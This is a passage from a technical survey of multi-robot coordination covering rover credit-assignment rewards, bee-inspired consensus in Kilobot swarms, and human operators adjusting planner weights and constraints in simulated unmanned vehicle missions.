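The difference reward gives rovers little to learn from when a task needs a team. Suppose a site is worth 12, but only if three rovers observe it together. The first two rovers to reach it each get a reward of 0. When the third arrives, all three rewards jump to 12, because removing any one rover would bring the total back to 0.

A rover that reaches the site alone therefore gets the same reward as one that stays where it started. The reward is still perfectly aligned with the system objective, which does not change until the third rover arrives, so the group score gives no guidance either.

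The rovers could find the site together by luck, but the odds worsen quickly as the required team grows. If each of ten rovers has an independent 5 percent chance of being near the site at a given moment, at least one is there 40 percent of the time. At least three are there about 1 percent of the time, and at least six about three times in a million.

Proper and Tumer (2013), in *Graphical Models in Continuous Domains for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with ten rovers and 30 sites. When each observation needed three rovers and the rovers started far apart, they did not learn to meet at sites, and the difference reward did not help. The rovers succeeded with coordination graphs, which link nearby rovers and learn the value of joint movements for each linked pair. An algorithm then searches for a good combination of movements, with three candidates for each rover.

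The difference reward was very useful when all the rovers started close together, because it taught them to spread out. If one rover was enough for an observation, the graphs only slowed learning. The difference reward solves crowding and the graphs solve meeting up, and some missions have both problems. The graphs also require rovers to coordinate their movements during the mission, whereas a rover trained in simulation no longer needs its reward once it is deployed.

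In 2016, Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues proposed another repair, which changes the reward itself. Their reward, D++, also credits a rover with what it would add if imaginary copies of itself joined it. A lone rover at the site worth 12 would then earn something for waiting there before any real partner arrives, because two copies would complete the team.

To make lucky meetings more likely, Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, add a reward for each rover's contribution to the team's exploration. The reward depends on how many observations in the team's record of the trial are similar to the rover's latest observation, compared with how many are similar to its previous one. Near a site, the program multiplies this reward by the site's value, so even a lone rover gets a signal that it has found something.

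The baseline rewarded each rover for varying its own observations, regardless of what the others had seen. When two sites each needed three to five rovers, and twice that many were available, the baseline did moderately well and the new reward did better. When a single site needed the whole team of three to six rovers, the baseline failed, while teams with the new reward learned to observe the site. Combining the two rewards sped up learning, but less so when there was only one site.

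These results come from ten runs per setting and do not include the difference reward or D++. It is also unclear why the new reward works. Aydeniz and colleagues say that a rover earns more when its observation fits the team's joint behaviour, but their published procedure reverses the sign before giving the reward, so a rover earns more for rarer observations.

*Entropy-Augmented Multi-Objective Policy Optimization in Multiagent Systems* (Santos, Aydeniz and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to missions with two objectives. Its program looks for a range of good compromises and gives a bonus to teams whose positions vary more during a trial. In one test, two rovers started near a pair of sites that gave 1 point per time step when both rovers visited, while a wall hid another pair that gave 5. The layout draws on *Multiagent Credit Assignment for Multi-Objective Coordination* (Thakar,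 Dixit and colleagues, 2025).

The bonus improved the range of compromises by 18 percent on average, but results varied so much between runs that the improvement could be due to chance. In a second test, where rovers had to choose between quick rewards and larger, later ones, the improvement was 48 percent, but this was based on only three runs.

Alignment is no longer guaranteed with such bonuses. Santos and colleagues warn that a large bonus can outweigh the real objectives, and the program would then favour teams for wandering around. The smallest bonus they tried looked the most promising.

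### The objective behind the reward

Even perfect alignment only ties a unit's reward to the system objective, G, which Wolpert and Tumer take as given. The proof that the difference reward is aligned holds for any formula in place of G, including G with its sign reversed, which would train rovers to collect as little information as possible.

The rover problem's objective, G, counts only the closest observation of each site, but Agogino and Tumer point out that 3-D imaging may use pictures of the same object from two rovers. If scientists wanted 3-D images and the designer kept G, a second rover at a site would get no reward for the view they needed, and it would learn to go elsewhere.

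G also has no penalty for collisions. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) adds one to a later version of the problem, so that rovers learn to avoid hitting each other. The original experiments could not have revealed either omission, because they scored every team with G, no matter which reward the team had trained on.

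## Robots that settle on the best option by consensus

With the difference reward, a rover doesn't have to calculate the system objective during a mission, but somebody still has to write that objective for use in training. A swarm that only needs to pick one of several options, such as a site for a base, can work without a system objective. The Starling satellites had to agree on their inputs, and the bidding drones had to agree on the winning bids. Robots that choose a site by consensus agree on the option itself, and none of them calculates what the choice is worth to the group.

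Honeybees choose their homes by consensus. In spring about half of a colony leaves the hive, and scouts look for suitable cavities. A scout that finds one returns and performs a waggle dance, which directs other scouts to the site. Scouts dance longer for better sites (List, 2009), so these sites draw more visitors, who then dance for them too. Scouts that favour one site may also give a stop signal to scouts dancing for another, and a bee that receives several stop signals gives up her site. According to *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, the colony decides when enough scouts support the same site, a threshold that biologists call a quorum.

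List notes that a honeybee swarm usually picks the best nest site available. Yet *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study* reports that most bees never visit a potential site and most of those that do visit only one, so hardly any compare two. Seeley and Buhrman (2001), in *Nest-site selection in honey bees*, attribute the swarm's success to parallel search, in which many scouts inspect different sites at once.

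Roboticists call the equivalent task the best-of-n problem, where n is the number of options. *The Best-of-n Problem in Robot Swarms* counts the swarm as having decided once a large majority of its robots favours the same option.

### One hundred Kilobots and two sites

Valentini, Ferrante and colleagues (2016), in *Collective decision with 100 Kilobots*, tested the idea on a large group of real robots. A Kilobot is 3.3 centimetres across, moves on vibrating motors at up to a centimetre a second, and can exchange infrared messages over about 20 centimetres.

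The robots started in a central area, the nest, with site A at one end of the arena and site B at the other. Beacons at the sites broadcast a quality of 1 for A and 0.5 for B, whereas robots on a real mission would have to measure quality themselves. Half the robots began with the opinion that A was best, and the other half that B was.

Each robot then repeated the same cycle. It drove to the site it favoured, recorded the quality and came back, which took about six minutes on average. In the nest it wandered while advertising its opinion for an average of 8.4 minutes multiplied by the site's quality, so supporters of A advertised about twice as long as supporters of B. In the last three seconds it recorded its neighbours' opinions, added its own and adopted the majority opinion.

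Each message contained the sender's opinion and a random number that listeners used to avoid counting the same neighbour twice. Messages did not include the site's quality, which influenced other robots only through how long the sender advertised the site.

### How longer advertising produces a majority

A simpler rule is for a robot to copy the choice of one neighbour picked at random. If robots also advertise their choices in proportion to quality, the method is what Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo (2014) call the weighted voter model in *Self-Organized Collective Decision Making*.

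Suppose all 100 robots reconsider once per round. In the first round, 50 robots advertise A the whole time and 50 advertise B half the time. A robot that listens at a random moment therefore hears A with a probability of 50 / (50 + 25), or two-thirds. If every robot copies one neighbour, about 67 favour A after the first round. In the next round the chance of hearing A is 67 / (67 + 16.5), or 80 percent. The ratio of A's supporters to B's doubles every round because A is twice as good:

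new ratio = old ratio × (quality of A / quality of B).

Suppose each robot follows the majority rule, counting its own opinion and those of four neighbours. In the first round, a supporter of A has an 11 percent chance of switching, because at least three of the four neighbours must favour B. A supporter of B has a 59 percent chance of finding at least three neighbours who favour A, and so of switching. A therefore keeps 44 of its 50 supporters and gains 30, which brings it to 74.

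| Robots favouring A | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one neighbour | 50 | 67 | 80 | 89 | 94 |
| Majority of five | 50 | 74 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Copy one neighbour | 20 | 33 | 50 | 67 | 80 |
| Majority of five | 20 | 17 | 12 | 5 | 1 |

The majority rule is faster from an even start, but it amplifies an early lead for the wrong site. When only 20 robots favour A at first, A's longer advertising cannot make up for B's head start. With copying, the swarm still settles on A, because a better site gains ground as long as it has some supporters at the start. That holds exactly only for an infinitely large swarm. In a real one, the last few supporters of A might all happen to copy supporters of B.

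### Speed and accuracy

Valentini and colleagues ran the Kilobot experiment 20 times, for 90 minutes each. In half the runs a robot could count up to five opinions, including its own, and in the other half up to 25, although it rarely had that many neighbours. Robots actually counted an average of 4.4 opinions in the first set of runs and 8.6 in the second.

The researchers estimated statistically that the swarm reached 90 percent agreement on A after 66 to 80 minutes with the smaller groups and 55 to 69 minutes with the larger ones. All 20 runs ended with a broad majority for A, though almost never with every robot. This is good evidence that the method works on cheap hardware, but not that it is very accurate. A swarm that chose wrongly 14 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of choosing correctly in all 20 runs. The task was also fairly easy, with one site twice as good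 as the other and an even start.

Valentini and colleagues used mathematical models to study harder cases. The models matched the experiment once the researchers stretched the timescale by a factor of three. They suspect the real robots were slower because they got in each other's way. In the models, larger groups decided faster but needed more initial support for A to choose it reliably. The majority rule was 1.9 times as fast as copying in the Kilobot setting, and about 20 times as fast when B was 99 percent as good as A.

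Copying is slow when the options are similar in quality. If B's quality is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the simple calculation above takes 21 rounds instead of four to get from an even split to 90 percent. But choosing the wrong site then loses only a tenth of the possible quality, so an operator may reasonably accept more errors between similar sites in exchange for a quick decision. A count of correct choices does not reflect how little these errors lose. *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities* (2022) compared copying with a rule based on stop signals on both accuracy and reward, and found that the two rules maximise different measures.

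### Why averaging does not find the best option

Engineers also use "consensus" for a different process, in which every unit moves its own number towards its neighbours' numbers:

new xᵢ = xᵢ + ε × Σⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is unit i's value, the sum covers its neighbours j, and ε is a small step size. Suppose three robots stand in a line and hold the values 10, 4 and 1. If ε is one-third, the values become 8, 5 and 2 after one step, then 7, 5 and 3, and gradually converge to 5.

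If every link works in both directions, each exchange adds to one robot's value exactly what it subtracts from the other's. The total stays at 15, so the only value the three robots can agree on is the average, 5. They reach it if the network is connected and the step size is small enough.

An operator wants the average if the three numbers are noisy measurements of the same water temperature. But if they are scores for three different sites, no site scored 5, and the robots no longer have a record of which one scored 10. Averaging the sites' coordinates is no better, since the midpoint between two good landing sites may be in a lake.

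The robots could instead pass on the highest score they have heard and the site's name. In the example, all three would know about the score of 10 after two steps. But one broken sensor reporting 100 would determine the whole swarm's choice. When robots advertise, a false reading prolongs one robot's advertising for one cycle, and any robot persuaded by that advertising goes to the site and takes its own reading.

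### Waiting when every site is poor

In the rounds above, only the ratio between the qualities matters. Sites with qualities of 0.1 and 0.05 produce the same numbers as sites with qualities of 1 and 0.5, so the swarm would commit to the better of two bad sites as readily as to the better of two good ones.

Stop signals can prevent this. Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analysed a model of a honeybee swarm that has found two sites. If both have the same value v, the share of scouts committed to site A changes at the rate

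vu − a/v + vua − sab,

where a and b are the shares committed to A and B, u is the uncommitted share and s is the strength of the stop signals. The first term is for scouts that discover A themselves, and the second for scouts that lose interest in it. The third is for scouts that A's dancers recruit, and the fourth for those that B's supporters stop.

When two sites have the same value v, and v is above 1, the swarm stays evenly split unless s is greater than 4v³ / (v² − 1)². This threshold is 3.6 for two sites worth 2 and 1.7 for two sites worth 3. With s at 2, the swarm therefore picks one of two sites worth 3 at random but stays split between two sites worth 2. In the split swarm, about 19 percent of the scouts remain uncommitted and free to search. In a simulation by Pais and colleagues, a swarm stayed split between two poor sites until scouts found a better one, which it then chose.

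A bee swarm can't wait indefinitely, because it lives on the honey it took along. If s gradually rises to 4, the swarm settles for one of the sites worth 2. A designer can program the same deadline into robots. With stronger stop signals, however, two sites must differ more before the swarm reliably tells them apart.

With more than two sites, strong signalling can also make a swarm settle on a bad one. In *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees* (2016), when one site was twice as good as the rest, the modelled swarm always chose it if signalling was weak, but could settle on any of the others if signalling was strong.

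### When the best site is hard to reach or find

*The Best-of-n Problem in Robot Swarms* defines an option's cost as the average time a robot needs to take one sample of its quality. This cost can affect the decision even if the robots do not measure it, because a robot cannot advertise an option while it is still travelling.

Suppose site A has a quality of 1 and site B has 0.8, so robots advertise A for 10 minutes and B for 8. Exploring A takes 15 minutes, including travel, but exploring B takes 5. A supporter of A then spends 10 of every 25 minutes advertising, and a supporter of B spends 8 of every 13. With 50 supporters each, about 20 robots are advertising A at any moment and 31 are advertising B, so listeners hear about the better site 39 percent of the time.

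| Switches per minute | From A to B | From B to A | Site that gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one neighbour | 1.2 | 1.5 | A |
| Majority of five | 1.0 | 0.7 | B |

Copying still favours A because B's supporters return sooner and so reconsider more often. Together they reconsider about 3.8 times a minute, compared with 2 for A's supporters. The majority rule exaggerates the imbalance in what robots hear, so the swarm drifts to the nearer, worse site. Whether B is worse depends on how much the operator cares about travel time, but the majority rule in effect gives travel time a weight that nobody chose.

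Some of the best sites are also hard to find. Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, studied this with models, simulations and 24 runs with 50 Kilobots on a floor of red and blue tiles. Occasionally a robot ignored its neighbours and took its information from the colour of the tile beneath it. The researchers could make red both the better option and the rarer colour. Copying neighbours left the swarm evenly divided when blue was 92 percent as good as red, about a quarter of the tiles were red, and only 5 percent of updates came from the floor.

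Zakir and colleagues compared copying with cross-inhibition, a robotic version of the stop signal. With cross-inhibition, a robot that hears a conflicting opinion becomes uncommitted, and only uncommitted robots adopt a neighbour's opinion. The swarm reached a clear majority no matter how rare the red tiles were, but the majority was sometimes for blue, so the method is better suited to tasks where staying together matters more than choosing correctly.

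Such conflicts between quality and cost are probably common outside the laboratory, but *The Best-of-n Problem in Robot Swarms* found only two lines of research on them. It also points out that energy use and danger affect the choice only if they take up a robot's time. Otherwise the designer has to include them in the quality score.

### Consensus compared with a system objective

A Kilobot needs very little computing power or memory. It stores one opinion, one quality and a short list of what its neighbours favour, and none of this grows with the size of the swarm. The robots do not need long-range radios either. *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a kilobot swarm* (2023) found that moving around let Kilobots reach nearly as much agreement as if every robot could communicate with all the others. In simulations by Zakir and colleagues, cross-inhibition took about as long with 250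 robots as with 50, while copying took longer in the larger swarm.

But this simplicity means the robots need more time and travel to decide. In one Kilobot run, Valentini and colleagues logged 652 decisions, each followed by a trip to a site. The beacons broadcast exact values, so a central computer in contact with the robots would have needed only one reading from each site to find the best one. Starling's planner handled far more options every second.

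Consensus tolerates broken robots well. On average 0.7 Kilobots failed per run, and others moved too poorly to reach a site, but the majority was always correct. Silent robots may do little harm beyond delaying the decision. *Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making* (2026) analyses ten runs in which 100 Kilobots, some of them not signalling, stayed undecided between two identical sites before a majority formed. Averaging is more fragile, since one robot that never updates its value eventually causes all the others to adopt that value.

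Robots that keep advertising the wrong option are more dangerous than silent ones. Zakir and colleagues show that stubborn robots, tampered messages and independent discoveries have the same effect in their equations, so all three can be measured as the share of opinion updates that do not reflect other robots' opinions. With options of quality 1 and 0.92, copying produced a stable majority only if this share was at most 5 percent. Cross-inhibition worked with up to about 17 percent, or 40 percent if robots always became uncommitted before changing sides. A small share of such updates helped cross-inhibition by dislodging swarms that would otherwise have stayed with the worse option.

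A system objective is better than consensus at trading several criteria against each other. A robot seeking consensus can combine criteria into its quality score. *How robots in a large group make decisions as a whole?* (Valentini, 2019) gives the example of bees that weigh a cavity's volume, height and exposure to the sun. But the score rates each option separately, and the whole swarm will choose the same one. It cannot reflect that a second visit to a site is worthless or that two sites together are worth more than either alone. Consensus would therefore send all three survey drones from the first example to the same site.

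Changing the goal is also slower. An operator can send every robot a new way of scoring quality, but the robots then have to revisit the sites and reach consensus again. Suppose 95 of 100 robots favour B when a change of goal makes A twice as good as B. With the copying rule, A would need eight rounds to reach 90 percent support, which would take well over an hour at the Kilobots' pace. With the majority rule, the five robots that favour A would switch to B. If all 100 robots favoured B, none would visit A, and the swarm could not switch under either rule. When goals may change, designers therefore keep a minority of robots exploring and accept less than full agreement.

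### Ranking the options and dividing the work

Some designs combine agreement with scoring. In *Collective Ranking of Environmental Signals through Gaussian Belief Propagation* (2026), patrolling robots rank every site by the estimated severity of its signal instead of choosing a single site. They use Gaussian belief propagation, in which neighbours exchange estimates and the uncertainty of each. Unlike the three robots that averaged their scores down to 5, they keep a separate estimate for each site, so the best one is not lost.

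Shared estimates could also supply the values in a system objective. The swarm could then send most of its robots to the worst-affected site and a few to the next two, which a best-of-n decision doesn't allow. But each robot has to store and transmit more data, because the amount grows with the number of sites.

A swarm could instead choose an area by consensus and then divide the tasks there by auction, but every robot would first have to detect when the consensus decision is over. The Kilobots in Valentini and colleagues' experiment did not, and kept visiting and advertising sites until the researchers ended the run. *Stochastic Filtering for Quorum Sensing in Robot Swarms under Anonymous Communication* (2026) addresses this problem for simple robots whose messages do not identify the sender. Such a robot cannot easily tell whether ten messages come from ten supporters or from one that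 it keeps meeting. If it overestimates the support, it may leave for one site while most of the swarm is still choosing, which splits the group.

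## Operators who change the weights during a mission

A swarm that plans with a system objective can change its plan much faster than one that decides by consensus, because an operator only has to change the weights.

Some operators have wanted this kind of control. *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) describes an experiment in which people supervised several vehicles through a planner with fixed weights. The planner frustrated about 35 percent of them, and one complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". A follow-up experiment let some operators change the weights mid-mission. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) reports this experiment, and Clare's thesis gives the detailed results.

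### Thirty operators and three interfaces

Each of the 30 participants supervised four simulated vehicles: a fixed-wing drone, a rotary-wing drone, a boat and an armed drone. Participants had to search an area of land and water for ten hidden, moving targets, identify the ones their vehicles found, and approve strikes on hostile targets when the rules allowed. They also answered questions by text chat. The vehicles divided up the work with the consensus-based bundle algorithm. Participants could create search tasks and accept, reject or modify a proposed schedule, but they could not give a task to a particular vehicle.

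Ten participants used a planner with a fixed objective, which rewarded assigning many tasks, especially important ones, and moving between them quickly. Another ten could select one of five priorities at a time, and the last ten could select any combination.

| Priority | Effect when selected | Weight if selected | Weight if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area coverage | Vehicles explore unsearched ground on their own | 1.0 | 0.05 |
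| Search tasks | Vehicles go where the operator has asked them to search or circle | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Target tracking | Vehicles follow known targets | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Strikes | The armed drone plans strikes on tracked hostile targets, subject to approval | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fuel efficiency | Vehicles travel more slowly and refuel less often | 1.0 | 0.05 |

Strikes had a weight of 0 unless the operator selected them, so that the planner would not plan one without permission. The researchers offered only "on" and "off" because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value. They chose the weights after pilot tests, aiming for vehicle behaviour that made sense to operators.

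Each participant ran two 20-minute missions. The rules of engagement, which set priorities and limits on the use of force, stayed the same in one mission and changed every five minutes in the other.

### Turning new rules into new weights

The planner could not read the rules, so the operator had to translate them. This table shows a natural translation for the group that could combine priorities.

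| Minute | Rules of engagement | Priorities to select |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cover as much area as possible; tracking is low priority; no strikes | Area coverage |
| 5 | Search the southeast and southwest; second, track known targets; no strikes | Search tasks, target tracking |
| 10 | Track all targets closely; second, save fuel; third, strike hostile targets | Target tracking, fuel efficiency, strikes |
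| 15 | Strike all hostile targets | Strikes, target tracking |

At minute 5, the operator would lower the weight on area coverage from 1.0 to 0.05 and raise the weights on search tasks and target tracking from 0.05 to 1.0. Target tracking would stay on at minute 15, although the new rules do not mention it, because a vehicle had to be tracking a target before the armed drone could strike.

The rules at minute 10 rank three priorities, but neither interface could express that ranking. Suppose a survey swarm should follow drifting buoys first, save fuel second and map the coast third. Plan P follows every buoy, scores 0.4 for fuel and maps nothing. Plan Q follows half the buoys, scores 0.5 for fuel and maps the whole coast. If all three priorities have a weight of 1.0, P scores 1.4 and Q scores 2.0, so the planner abandons half the buoys mainly to map the coast, the least important goal. With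 weights of 1, 0.3 and 0.1, P would score 1.12 and Q 0.75, so the planner would choose P. Clare and colleagues suggest that future interfaces could offer high, medium and low settings or let operators rank their priorities.

### Better awareness, similar performance

The type of interface made no significant difference to overall mission performance. These are the averages for the mission with changing rules.

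| | Fixed objective | One priority | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered | 59.5% | 61.1% | 62.7% |
| Targets found | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| Time that known targets were under tracking | 87.5% | 85.0% | 88.5% |
| Chat questions answered correctly | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Unknown targets correctly relabelled | 47% | 77% | 90% |
| Time to answer the first chat question | 21.8 s | 8.9 s | 8.8 s |
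| Time to answer the last chat question | 11.5 s | 10.2 s | 6.2 s |
| Confidence, self-rated from 1 to 5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Performance, self-rated from 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

Adjustable weights may still be useful. When the rules stayed the same, participants with the fixed objective found 72 percent of the targets, compared with 87 percent for those with one priority and 84 percent for those who could combine priorities. With only ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The fixed-objective group could also steer the vehicles by creating search tasks, which may have made up for some of the missing control.

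The clearest benefit was in situational awareness, or how well operators knew what was going on. The group that could combine priorities answered chat questions more accurately than the fixed-objective group across both missions, and was better at relabelling unknown targets as friendly or hostile when new intelligence arrived. Clare and colleagues suggest that managing the goals kept these operators more engaged. The chat scores are based on very few answers, though. The mission with changing rules had only two questions, so a score of 95 percent means one wrong answer from the whole group, and 70 percent means six.

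Adjusting the weights did not noticeably increase the workload. The groups spent similar shares of their time on the controls, averaging 38 to 46 percent, and rated their workload about the same. The faster replies suggest that participants with adjustable weights sometimes had spare attention, but two other reaction-time tests in the same mission showed no significant difference.

People who could combine priorities rated their confidence and performance highest, but their measured performance was no better, and they were not significantly more satisfied with the planner's plans. An organisation that judged the interface by its users' confidence would therefore overestimate how much it improved the mission.

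### Following the changing rules

Selecting a single priority helped with one of the new goals. In the first five minutes, when the goal under the rules was to find new targets, the one-priority group found an average of 7.0 of the ten targets, versus 5.8 for the fixed-objective group and 5.9 for the group that could combine priorities. But the one-priority group did not cover significantly more ground, which is what the rules literally specified. The groups also tracked targets about equally well between minutes 10 and 15, when tracking was the top priority.

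Three participants, all in the one-priority group, broke the rules by destroying a target during the first ten minutes. The planner scheduled strikes only if the operator selected them, and the operator had to approve every launch, so each violation apparently took two human decisions.

Frequent switching may have contributed. The one-priority group changed the objective an average of 28.3 times per mission, or once every 42 seconds, while the group that could combine priorities changed it 12.4 times. Clare also lists inexperience, training and poor design as possible causes. Chance is another possibility, since three violations distributed at random among the 30 participants would all fall in the same group about 9 percent of the time.

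The operators with the fixed objective all obeyed the ban, but they could not stop the planner from proposing strikes. To refuse a strike, as the ban required, they had to press a button that also changed the target's label from hostile to unknown, which put false information on the map. All ten pressed it at least once, and many did not restore the label when the rules later allowed strikes. The researchers therefore left this group out when they compared the number of targets destroyed.

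### How far the results go

The participants were mostly students, with an average age of 21, and only one had military experience. An earlier experiment with the same system found no difference in performance or workload between people with and without military experience. The simulated sensors never missed a target or raised a false alarm. Real operators would have to decide whether a missed target meant that the weights were wrong or that a camera had failed.

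The number of statistical tests is a more serious problem. Clare counts about 36, enough to expect roughly two false positives. After a strict correction, the main differences between interfaces that remain significant are in the self-ratings and the number of weight changes. The fixed-objective group's slower first chat reply is borderline. The improvement in situational awareness is no longer significant, so it is promising but needs to be replicated.

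The experiment also could not show what happens when the objective leaves out something important. The researchers chose the five priorities because they matched the measures of performance, and participants knew how they would be judged. Clare and colleagues leave open whether operators did better than a well-designed planner could alone. Testing that would require a planner that changed its own weights whenever the rules changed.

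Even operators with the most control did not always understand the planner. One who could combine priorities wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Three of the 20 people with adjustable weights thought the planner favoured some priorities over others with the same weight. Clare suggests the planner's performance or design may have caused this. Another possibility is that some priorities' scores varied more between plans than others, a problem that Starling's software reduced by rescaling its rewards.

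### When people and the formula disagree

Clare describes an earlier study by Forest and colleagues in which six people planned missions for several drones before launch. One version of the software let them adjust sliders for five factors: target value, risk, distance, mission time and the share of available missiles used. Their instructions encouraged them to maximise target value and minimise time.

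A version in which people could not change the objective produced the best plans, judged on value and time. Yet participants gave their highest ratings to the version with the most user control. In discussions afterwards, they said they had set their own limits on risk and considered factors besides value and time.

Whether the drones planned badly depends on what the operators meant the instructions to cover. Suppose two survey plans take equally long. Plan A maps 30 units of ground with a 20 percent chance of losing a drone, and plan B maps 28 units with a 2 percent chance. Plan A scores higher under a formula that counts only mapped ground and time. Choosing B gives up 2 units of ground to reduce the chance of a loss by 18 percentage points, which is worthwhile if a drone is worth more than about 11 units of mapped ground (2 / 0.18 = 11.1).

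The person who picks B has made a mistake if the organisation has plenty of cheap drones, but if it needs the drone again tomorrow, the formula is wrong. The score can't be used to tell which is the case because it doesn't account for losing a drone. The formula in Forest and colleagues' study left out something that participants cared about, but participants also set their own risk tolerances, which may not have matched what a commander would accept. The people responsible for the mission could settle this by deciding beforehand how much a loss matters and including that in the objective.

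### Later studies of operators

A few later studies support parts of these findings, although none repeats the comparison between fixed and adjustable weights. The closest is *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments* (Ray, Pandey and Ahmed, 2026), in which ten public-safety experts tested an interface for directing search-and-rescue drones. Their median experience was 13.5 years, so they were much closer to real users than Clare's students. They drew areas on a map, marked places to visit or avoid, and set priorities for features. The software then turned these inputs into a map of rewards.

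The rewards matched the experts' preferences at least as well as those from a standard learning method, with about a tenth of the data and computing time. The experts found the interface easy to learn but thought more training would help before operational use. This is good evidence that professionals can communicate priorities to a planner quickly, though it does not show that their searches would find more people.

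Other studies suggest that many but not all operators like to direct a swarm at a high level. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 14 of 24 participants preferred to give high-level commands to a helper robot, and the other ten preferred to steer it directly. Direct control was more precise but needed constant attention. In Clare's experiment, 53 percent of participants wanted to assign vehicles to tasks themselves.

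Operators can also find a mission harder or easier without much change in the results. Hunt, Landowska and Maior (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, found that small changes in swarm size hardly affected performance, but the workload operators perceived depended on both the size and the direction of the change.

Operators may also need more help judging plans than a set of weights provides. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* that people managing simulated vehicles decided faster and more accurately when the software recommended an option. Extra information improved their decisions only when it came with a recommendation.

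### Plans that no weights can select

An operator can't make a swarm choose certain plans, however carefully they set the weights. Suppose a swarm can map a coast, sample its water, or do some of both. These three plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), where the first number is the score for mapping and the second is the score for sampling. The weights add up to 1.

| Weight on mapping | Mapping plan (10, 0) | Sampling plan (0, 10) | Balanced plan (4, 4) |
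|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The totals for the mapping and sampling plans always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. The balanced plan always scores 4, so the swarm never chooses it. If an operator moves the weight on mapping from 0.49 to 0.51, the swarm switches from all sampling to all mapping.

The balanced plan may still be what the operator wants. It is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other plan does better on one goal without doing worse on another. The problem arises when the swarm has to commit to one plan. If it could instead spend half its time on each extreme plan and collect half of each score, it would get (5, 5) and wouldn't need the balanced plan.

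This also happens in ordinary route planning. In *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023) planned routes past two obstacles, weighing a short path against keeping clear of them. Many good compromises between the two objectives could not be reached with any choice of weights, however finely adjusted.

Their alternative is to choose the plan whose largest weighted cost is smallest. In the coastal example, the cost for each goal can be how far the plan falls short of 10. The shortfalls are (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6), so with weights of 0.5 the largest weighted costs are 5, 5 and 3. The method therefore chooses the balanced plan, as it does for any weight on mapping between 0.375 and 0.625. With a small extra term to break ties, it can select any Pareto-optimal plan.

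However, weighted maximization can take much more computing than a weighted sum. Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* that finding the best route through a network with weighted maximization is NP-hard, whereas a weighted sum can be solved efficiently. Their search method is 10 to 100 times faster than earlier ones and finds plans of similar quality, but it does not guarantee the best plan.

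This scoring method also causes a problem for drones that bid on tasks. Suppose one task would add 4 to mapping and another would add 4 to sampling. Either task alone leaves the largest shortfall at 10, so a drone would bid nothing for it. But once another drone has taken the mapping task, the sampling task reduces the largest shortfall from 10 to 6. A task's value can therefore rise as the swarm takes on others, which violates diminishing returns.

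An operator can also set a minimum for one goal and maximise the other. Requiring a sampling score of at least 3 rules out the mapping plan, and the balanced plan has the highest mapping score of those that remain. But the operator has to know what minimum is realistic. Requiring at least 5 would select the sampling plan, and requiring at least 11 would rule out every plan.

Operators could also compare the trade-offs directly. The planner in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) approximates the whole set of Pareto-optimal plans in a single search. The comparison is probably more useful before a mission than during one whose rules change every five minutes.

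### Low weights, zero weights and constraints

A minimum for sampling is a hard constraint, a condition that every plan must meet whatever its score. A low weight, by contrast, only makes something less important, and a weight of zero removes it from the score without forbidding it.

Suppose an operator wants survey drones to stay out of a bird reserve. The reward for mapping the reserve is 40 at full weight, and travel subtracts 1. Some shortcuts to other sites also cross the reserve.

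| Setting | Enter to map the reserve? | Enter for a shortcut that saves 3? | Enter for a shortcut that saves 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.05 on mapping the reserve | Yes, for 2 − 1 = 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Weight of 0 on mapping the reserve | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weight of 0 and a penalty of 5 for entering | No | No | Yes |
| Constraint against entering | No | No | No |

In Clare's experiment, a weight of 0 stopped the planner from scheduling strikes, because the vehicles gained nothing from them. But the operator could restore the weight at any time, even when the rules prohibited strikes. A constraint that blocked strikes until minute 10 would have prevented all three violations. The fixed-objective group also would not have had to change the targets' labels to refuse strikes.

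Someone has to keep constraints up to date, though. If nobody lifts the ban at minute 10, the software will block actions that the rules now allow. Several constraints together may also rule out every possible plan, and then someone has to decide which to relax. Weights are therefore better for preferences that the swarm may trade against each other, and constraints for limits that it must not cross for any gain.

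Practitioners expect operators to use both constraints and adjustable settings. In *Industry Led Use-Case Development for Human-Swarm Operations*, Clark, Naiseh and colleagues asked 11 professionals from defence and maritime organisations to design missions for swarms. In the combined scenario, a swarm of drones searches for survivors after a hurricane. The operator constrains the swarm by assigning blocks of airspace and time limits, and adjusts settings such as battery use and how closely the drones stay together.

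### When only some units receive the new weights

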